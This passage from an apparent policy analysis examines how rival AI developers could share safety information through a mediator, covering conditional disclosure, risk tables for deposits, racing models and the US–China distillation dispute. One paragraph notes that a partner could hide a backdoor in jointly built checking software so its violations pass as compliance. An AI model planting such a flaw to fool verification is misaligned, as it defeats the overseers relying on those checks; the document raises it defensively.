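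A strong B could prevent the war by letting A's inspectors see its army. A would then offer slightly more than 0.7, and both would do better than by fighting. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in B's defences that A could attack. If B would lose more from that attack than from the war, it keeps the inspectors out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other side's device. B's device reveals B's army only if A's device is bound to accept a fair division and not to attack the weak point. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes A. They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others were punishing it. These include the outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

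They assume that commitments are binding and that nobody can disclose anything false, which means q is 0 in the deposit game. They describe these abilities as out of reach for current systems, so their result shows what ideal technology could achieve.

An escrow is a rougher way to get some of the same benefit. The original approach was meant to work without a mediator, but A and B have the escrow, E, which can hold B's information until A has met its side of the bargain. E may not even need a promise about B's weak point, because a clean room could let A confirm that B's army is strong without revealing anything else.

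### Which safety work can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues looked for the areas of technical safety research where cooperation carries the least risk. They asked whether working together could:

- advance AI capabilities everywhere
- help a rival more than it helps the other side
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure
- give someone an opportunity to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor

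They then applied these questions to four areas:

| Area | Main risks | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner could plant a backdoor | Good |
| Shared protocols, such as a definition of an incident | A country may push standards that favour its own companies | Good |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and research software | Partners could use it to build more capable or harmful systems | Harder |
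| Evaluation methods | Tests may reveal weapons knowledge or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

Tests can unexpectedly advance capabilities. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. An evaluator who shares a prompt like that to measure a model's full ability also shares a way to improve the model. Sharing a test for false or biased answers would carry little of this risk, so the risk depends on the specific topic as much as the research area.

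Backdoors are a risk even in the safer areas. If A and B designed E's checking software together, B could hide a flaw that makes its own violations look like compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults.

They judged research projects, but the same questions work for deposits. The table below applies these questions to what A might deposit, assuming that B could read it.

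| Deposit | Advances AI generally | Helps B catch up | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of training records | No | No | No | Very little |
| Incident reports | Little | Little | Sometimes | Yes, until A fixes the fault |
| Test scores | Little | Little, but may show who is ahead | Little | Little |
| Weapons test questions | Little | Some | Yes | Yes |
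| Training data and records | Some | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Model weights | Some | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Algorithmic insights | Yes | Yes | Little | Depends on the insight |

Fingerprints rank first by a wide margin, followed by incident reports with the technical details removed. A clean room would reduce the risks in the lower rows, but not the risk of theft.

The assessment covers only risks and leaves the benefits of each area to future work. A fingerprint is very safe to share, but B learns nothing from it about how to prevent an accident. Rivals who always chose the safest deposit could end up with an escrow that hardly helps them.

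### Leaders, followers and outsiders

Supporters of pooling expect it to build confidence and spread safety methods. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports this view, because faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. But even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, both may race because each expects the other to.

A developer in the lead has good reason to worry about helping its rival. Suppose A is a year ahead, so it gains only 1 from B's deposit but still loses 2 by making its own. A would refuse an honest exchange even if deposits could be checked perfectly. The two could agree that A will deposit less, or B could offer something else, such as a limit on its own training.

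Helping B catch up could also make B less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the lagging state deploys such a technology only if it catches up with the leader. An escrow that leaked A's methods could remove that restraint.

When A is ahead of B, verification suits the pair better than exchange does. A may have little to learn from B's methods, but it would gain a lot from knowing that B isn't secretly catching up. B would gain from knowing that A isn't about to pull further ahead.

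An escrow could leave outsiders further behind, so the "moat-digging" objection to an antitrust exemption applies to it too. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't settle whether that would happen, because it includes two firms and no newcomers.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that fewer competitors are safer in most situations. When the teams are bitter enemies, information is public and μ equals 1, the risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The largest firms would probably like that result, but the model ignores higher prices, lost ideas and the danger of leaving so much power with two companies.

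A and B could reduce the problem by keeping their pool of warnings separate from any agreement to slow down. Smaller developers could then deposit incident reports without paying for a secure data centre, and receive the same warnings as everyone else. If E finds that a safety method adds little capability, its owner could publish it. Only developers with very large training runs would need the expensive checks.

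### The distillation dispute

The argument over Chinese developers' use of American models is a good test of how much rivals trust each other now. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have looked unusual. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity.

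The US government took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

On 8 September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

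China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies use everywhere, and said some American firms had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said Washington was applying a double standard to protect American dominance in AI. The ministry also objected to security agencies stepping into a commercial matter, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but said it was willing to hold talks.

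The two governments disagree mainly about how much distillation there is and whether it is wrong, and less about whether it happens. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. The documents show that distillation is open and common, but not that anyone used thousands of false accounts.

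A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The US official said that when American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments.

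An escrow could in principle settle some of the facts. A would deposit the answers it gave to the suspicious accounts, and B would deposit its training data. E would search for the answers in the data and report only how many it found. Because text written by American models is common online, E should look for long answers to unusual questions and compare the number of matches with the number it finds for answers A gave to ordinary customers. To treat both sides equally, E should also check A's data for answers from B's models.

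B has little reason to agree, since a match could lead to sanctions. B could also remove the answers before depositing the data, so E would need fingerprints that B made during training, and nobody has been collecting those. Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether distillation is wrong.

The dispute also makes some deposits much harder to propose. American developers already think Chinese rivals can copy their models through ordinary access, so they would want strict limits on any test that let B collect answers. But later in September the two governments agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents, so hostility over distillation hasn't ruled out cooperation on accidents.

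Low trust also means that E has to catch more doctored deposits. Under the deposit game's payoffs, if A thinks there is only a 30% chance that B will deposit honestly, E has to catch about 87% of doctored deposits before A should deposit honestly itself.
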